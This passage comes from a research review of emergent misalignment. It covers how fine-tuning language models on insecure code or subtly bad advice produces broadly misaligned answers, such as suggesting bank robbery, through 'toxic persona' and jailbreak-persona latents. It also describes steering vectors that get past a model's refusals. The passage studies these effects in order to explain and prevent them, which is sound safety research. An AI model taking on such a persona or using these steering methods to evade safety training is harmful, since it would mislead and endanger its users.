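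Giordani also compared the weight changes that individual training examples would produce. Insecure code and the same code with an educational prompt often led to unrelated or opposed changes. However, Giordani subtracted a mean before comparing them, which can hide what the changes have in common. Nadaf measured how far the first training step on each dataset would push Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct towards misaligned answers. Across 75 groups of prompts, the effects of the two datasets correlated at 0.99, and the insecure dataset's effect was only about 7% larger. Models trained on the educational data gave slightly more misaligned answers (4.5% to 8.0%) than those trained on the insecure data (1.8% to 5.2%), so the original contrast between the datasets doesn't hold in every model.

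If harmful fine-tuning returned a model to its base state, the fine-tuned and base models should misbehave on the same questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested this with 32-billion-parameter Qwen models. On 1,414 everyday questions, the harmlessness scores of the misaligned models and their base models had an average correlation of 0.30, or about 9% of the variance. The average was the same on 320 questions designed to test harmfulness. The typical score also usually differed between the misaligned and base models. The correlation may overstate their resemblance, because some questions draw harmful answers from any model. A complete return to the base model is therefore unlikely, although a partial one remains possible.

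### The toxic persona latent in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the bad character inside GPT-4o. They fine-tuned the model on incorrect answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Each dataset made it broadly misaligned, while correct answers in the same fields did not. For example, after training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

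They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data and measured each latent's average activation on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning. They used steering to select the ten latents with the strongest influence on misalignment from the 1,000 whose activation increased most.

The researchers named the most influential latent "toxic persona". In pretraining text, it activates most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. In conversations, it also activates when users try to get around a model's rules by asking it to adopt a persona. Steering towards this latent made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. The change in this latent alone separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Several of the other nine latents represent sarcasm,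 so the change involved more than a shift towards evil.

The latent's activation rose substantially when only 5% of the training answers were bad, but misaligned answers did not appear until the share of bad answers reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

Two further results count against the idea that emergent misalignment is simply the loss of safety training. After fine-tuning on bad answers, a version of GPT-4o that had never received safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. This result is not decisive, because the version without safety training was still an assistant and had other effects of post-training to lose. In the second result, a misaligned model was fine-tuned on secure code, and after 35 short training steps only 0.1% of its answers were still misaligned. So few examples could hardly have rebuilt everything that post-training had taught,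 so the harmful training had probably suppressed it without erasing it.

Because the autoencoder was trained on pretraining data, it could easily have missed a representation that the harmful fine-tuning created. Wang and colleagues also did not compare the misaligned models with the base version of GPT-4o.

### Shifts along persona vectors

Chen and colleagues also used their persona vectors to track changes in character during fine-tuning. They built some datasets to induce evil, sycophancy or hallucination, and others that contained only mistakes in a particular subject. After training on wrong answers to mathematics problems, a model showed all three traits.

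Across the datasets, the change in each trait correlated strongly with how far the activations shifted along its persona vector. The researchers could also predict the change before training by projecting the dataset's answers and the model's own answers onto the vector. The difference between the two projections indicated how much of the trait the model would acquire.

This correlation fits amplification, but erosion could also produce it. If the base model scores higher on evil than the post-trained model, reverting to the base model would shift the activations along the evil vector.

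Steering against a persona vector after training reversed the change in character but made the model less capable. Steering towards the unwanted trait during training largely prevented the change, with little or no loss of ability. Chen and colleagues compare this to a vaccine. The steering already supplies the trait that helps to predict the bad answers, so training does less to build it into the weights, and the trait is mostly absent once the steering stops. Training thus seems to fit bad data partly by moving the model along the persona vector. The vectors came from post-trained models, so this doesn't show that the traits originated in pretraining.

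### Stronger villains and a weaker assistant

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) extended the search for persona latents to four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The researchers fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, and another copy on good answers in the same field. The harmful versions gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, and the harmless versions almost never did.

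Depending on the model and layer, between 7% and 27% of the SAE latents shifted at all under either kind of training. This range includes changes from harmless training, so it doesn't measure the share of latents involved in misalignment. A small fraction of the latents accounted for most of the total shift, and most of the 200 that rose or fell the most had no apparent connection to alignment.

Among the latents with a clear connection, those for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active in the harmful versions than in the harmless ones. Those for refusal, empathetic language and the assistant's identity became less active. The same models therefore showed both amplification and selective erosion.

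Both kinds of latent influenced the answers. Steering along a single jailbreak-persona latent in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. In a Llama model misaligned by medical advice, strengthening a weakened latent for the assistant's role reduced misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7%. This doesn't prove that the weakening of this latent caused the misalignment, since strengthening it enough might override a malicious character whatever the cause. Only a fifth of the latents selected for their descriptions could induce misalignment, so a sinister description is weak evidence that a latent causes misalignment.

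To find out where such latents might come from, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents, used as a substitute for the models' undisclosed pretraining data, for those that activated the latents most. Many of the top matches were about villains, domination or coercive control, while the latents for sarcasm were most active on mocking commentary about all kinds of subjects.

Fine-tuning on these documents made the models less coherent but did not reliably make them misaligned. Fine-tuning on conversational examples that another language model wrote from the same documents produced misalignment at rates of up to 10%. Vetter and colleagues suggest that harmful fine-tuning may attach an existing character to the assistant role instead of teaching a new one. Their experiment doesn't separate the effect of the conversational format from the effect of machine-written text. A document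 can also activate a latent without having helped to create it.

### Low-rank and full fine-tuning

In July 2026, Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, measured erosion and amplification in the same models. They also compared two ways of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two narrow matrices:

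W' = W + BA

If W has 5,120 rows and columns, B has r columns and A has r rows, where r is the rank. At rank 32, LoRA trains 327,680 numbers for this matrix, compared with about 26 million in full fine-tuning. This greatly reduces the computing resources needed for training, but restricts the change in W to at most 32 directions.

The researchers fine-tuned base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, and on secure code as a control. They defined an alignment axis that points from the base model to the post-trained model, and a persona axis that points from aligned answers to misaligned ones. The table shows the cosine between each axis and the shift that fine-tuning caused in the post-trained model. For full fine-tuning, the persona column covers four training runs.

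| Fine-tuning | Misaligned answers | Alignment axis | Persona axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, insecure code | 3.4% | −0.75 to −0.80 | +0.11 |
| LoRA, secure code | About 0.1% | −0.75 to −0.80 | About 0 |
| Full, insecure code | 0.3% | −0.75 to −0.80 | −0.10 to −0.05 |
| Full, secure code | About 0.2% | −0.75 to −0.80 | −0.08 to −0.05 |

All four models moved towards the base model to a similar degree, but only the one that also moved towards the misaligned persona gave a noticeable number of misaligned answers. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that emergent misalignment comes from amplifying the misaligned persona, not from eroding post-training. A result from the base model also supports this: it had no post-training to lose, but still gave misaligned answers 1.8% of the time after LoRA fine-tuning on insecure code.

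The result is strong evidence against a general return to the base model as the cause, but weaker evidence against the loss of something more specific, such as the refusal or assistant latents that Vetter and colleagues found. Drake and Eberstadt trained all the models on plain text without the chat template, so much of the movement along the alignment axis may reflect the change of format. They also derived the persona axis from LoRA models that had become misaligned, which makes a positive cosine more likely for those models.

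Their causal tests don't depend on these cosines. Adding the persona direction to another model with the same pretraining raised the rate of misaligned answers to 2.8%, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. In a model misaligned by bad medical advice, removing its own persona direction lowered the rate from 21% to 10%. The direction also separated misaligned from aligned answers in the base model, with an AUC of 0.89. But steering the base model along it mostly made the text incoherent, so the base model may represent this character without being able to express it reliably.

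Drake and Eberstadt attribute the difference between the methods to a shortcut. When training can change only a few directions, strengthening a character who would write insecure code is an easy way to fit the data. With more freedom, the model can learn the narrow skill separately. As the rank rose from 1 to 64, the share of misaligned answers fell from 10.4% to 1.3%. However, a small move towards the persona also lowered the loss on secure code, about 70% as steeply as on insecure code, so much of the shortcut isn't specific to insecure code. Full fine-tuning moved the model away from the persona on both datasets, so this reversal isn't a response to insecure code.

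The contrast between LoRA and full fine-tuning holds only under narrow conditions. It appeared when Qwen2.5-32B was trained on insecure code, with answers that never mention the code's flaws. In the 7B and 14B models, LoRA on the same data produced few misaligned answers at any rank. Full fine-tuning is also not safe in general. When the 32B model was fully fine-tuned on openly harmful medical advice, 22% of its answers were misaligned, and Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code also had a broad effect.

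### Removing a character during training

Nadaf's study, also from July 2026, tested a related pair of explanations. The first is that bad answers are evidence about the kind of author who would write them, as in the conditioning account of post-training. The second is that misalignment spreads because the weight changes for the narrow task happen to affect other behaviour. The first explanation requires the model to represent such an author before the harmful training begins.

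To find it, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same answers after descriptions of either a reckless or a cautious speaker. The differences in activation gave four directions for each of four subjects: medicine, finance, sport and code. On a scale where 1 means that two sets of directions span the same space, the average overlap between subjects was 0.51, compared with 0.0008 for random directions. Some of this overlap is expected, because the descriptions contrasted the same two kinds of speaker in every subject.

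Erasing the shared persona directions from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while erasing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. The persona directions existed before the harmful training, so the result is strong evidence that the training relies on them. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give. Nadaf notes that the intervention may have removed the model's ability to represent a bad character, or any character at all. Erasing the directions after training removed only about a third of the misalignment, so they seem more important for forming the disposition than for expressing it.

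Drake and Eberstadt found an apparently opposite effect. When they steered a 7B model away from the persona during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from 24% to 50%. The increase appeared in all three training runs, while steering in random directions did not cause an increase.

The difference between erasing a direction and subtracting it may explain this. Suppose fitting the bad answers requires a persona score of 3. Ordinary training raises the score from 0 to 3. If the researchers subtract 2 throughout training, the weights have to supply 5, and the score jumps to 5 when the subtraction stops. If they add 2, as in the vaccine experiment by Chen and colleagues, the weights supply only 1. If they erase the score completely, changing it can't reduce the loss, so the loss creates no pressure to raise it.

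Drake and Eberstadt also tested erasure while fine-tuning the 32B model on insecure code with LoRA. With erasure, 2.0% of coherent prose answers were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they erased a random direction, and the model kept most of the narrow coding behaviour. This agrees with Nadaf's result, although the reduction was smaller. The two studies also differ in model size, training data, fine-tuning method and number of directions, so the choice between erasing and subtracting may not explain all of the conflict.

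Nadaf's persona directions overlap with the Assistant Axis, at an average cosine of 0.57. Removing that overlap from the erased directions did not change the result, so damage to the Assistant Axis can't explain it. But the persona directions come from a post-trained model, so post-training could still have created or sharpened them.

### An audit of 53 traits

Post-training might also suppress traits other than evil and sycophancy. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, examined 53 traits in two post-trained models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They computed a persona vector for each trait and had gpt-oss-20b score, from 0 to 100, how strongly the answers showed the trait with and without steering.

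A trait counts as a default if it scores at least 70 without steering and gains at most 10 points from it. It counts as steerable if it scores below 70 but gains at least 10 points. It counts as resistant if it scores below 70 and gains little, or if the researchers can't obtain a usable vector. The table gives the number of default, steerable and resistant traits, in that order.

| Group of traits | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
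|---|---|---|
| Manner of a therapist (17) | 6, 10, 1 | 6, 10, 1 |
| General character (19) | 3, 16, 0 | 7, 7, 5 |
| Manner of a primary school teacher (8) | 6, 2, 0 | 7, 1, 0 |
| Conduct in carrying out tasks (9) | 9, 0, 0 | 9, 0, 0 |

The defaults mostly match what a developer would want from an assistant. A psychologist who had not seen the results judged seven of the therapist traits desirable, including all six defaults, such as empathy and trustworthiness. Nearly all of the ten undesirable traits, such as premature reassurance, were steerable. Exaggeration, sycophancy and invented facts were among the traits that steering increased most.

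Zeng and colleagues conclude that steering mainly brings out deviations from a model's defaults. The scale explains some of this pattern, because a trait that already scores 92 can gain at most eight points. They also steered Qwen3-8B towards two general traits at once, in all 171 pairs. In 40 pairs, all made up of two steerable traits, both traits became much weaker than when steered alone. The defaults seem harder to displace than the steerable traits.

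Zeng and colleagues could steer Qwen3-8B toward evil, but they could not compute an evil vector from gpt-oss-20b in the usual way because it refused to write the necessary examples. A vector from a fine-tuned variant with weaker safeguards made the original gpt-oss-20b give many evil answers, though it sometimes still refused after considering its safety policy in its written reasoning. A model can therefore respond to a vector for a trait even when the usual method can't extract one from it. This evidence is preliminary because the scores varied widely and the researchers did not test random directions for comparison. They also did not examine the base version of either model, so it is unclear whether post-training suppressed a steerable trait or the trait was already rare after pretraining.
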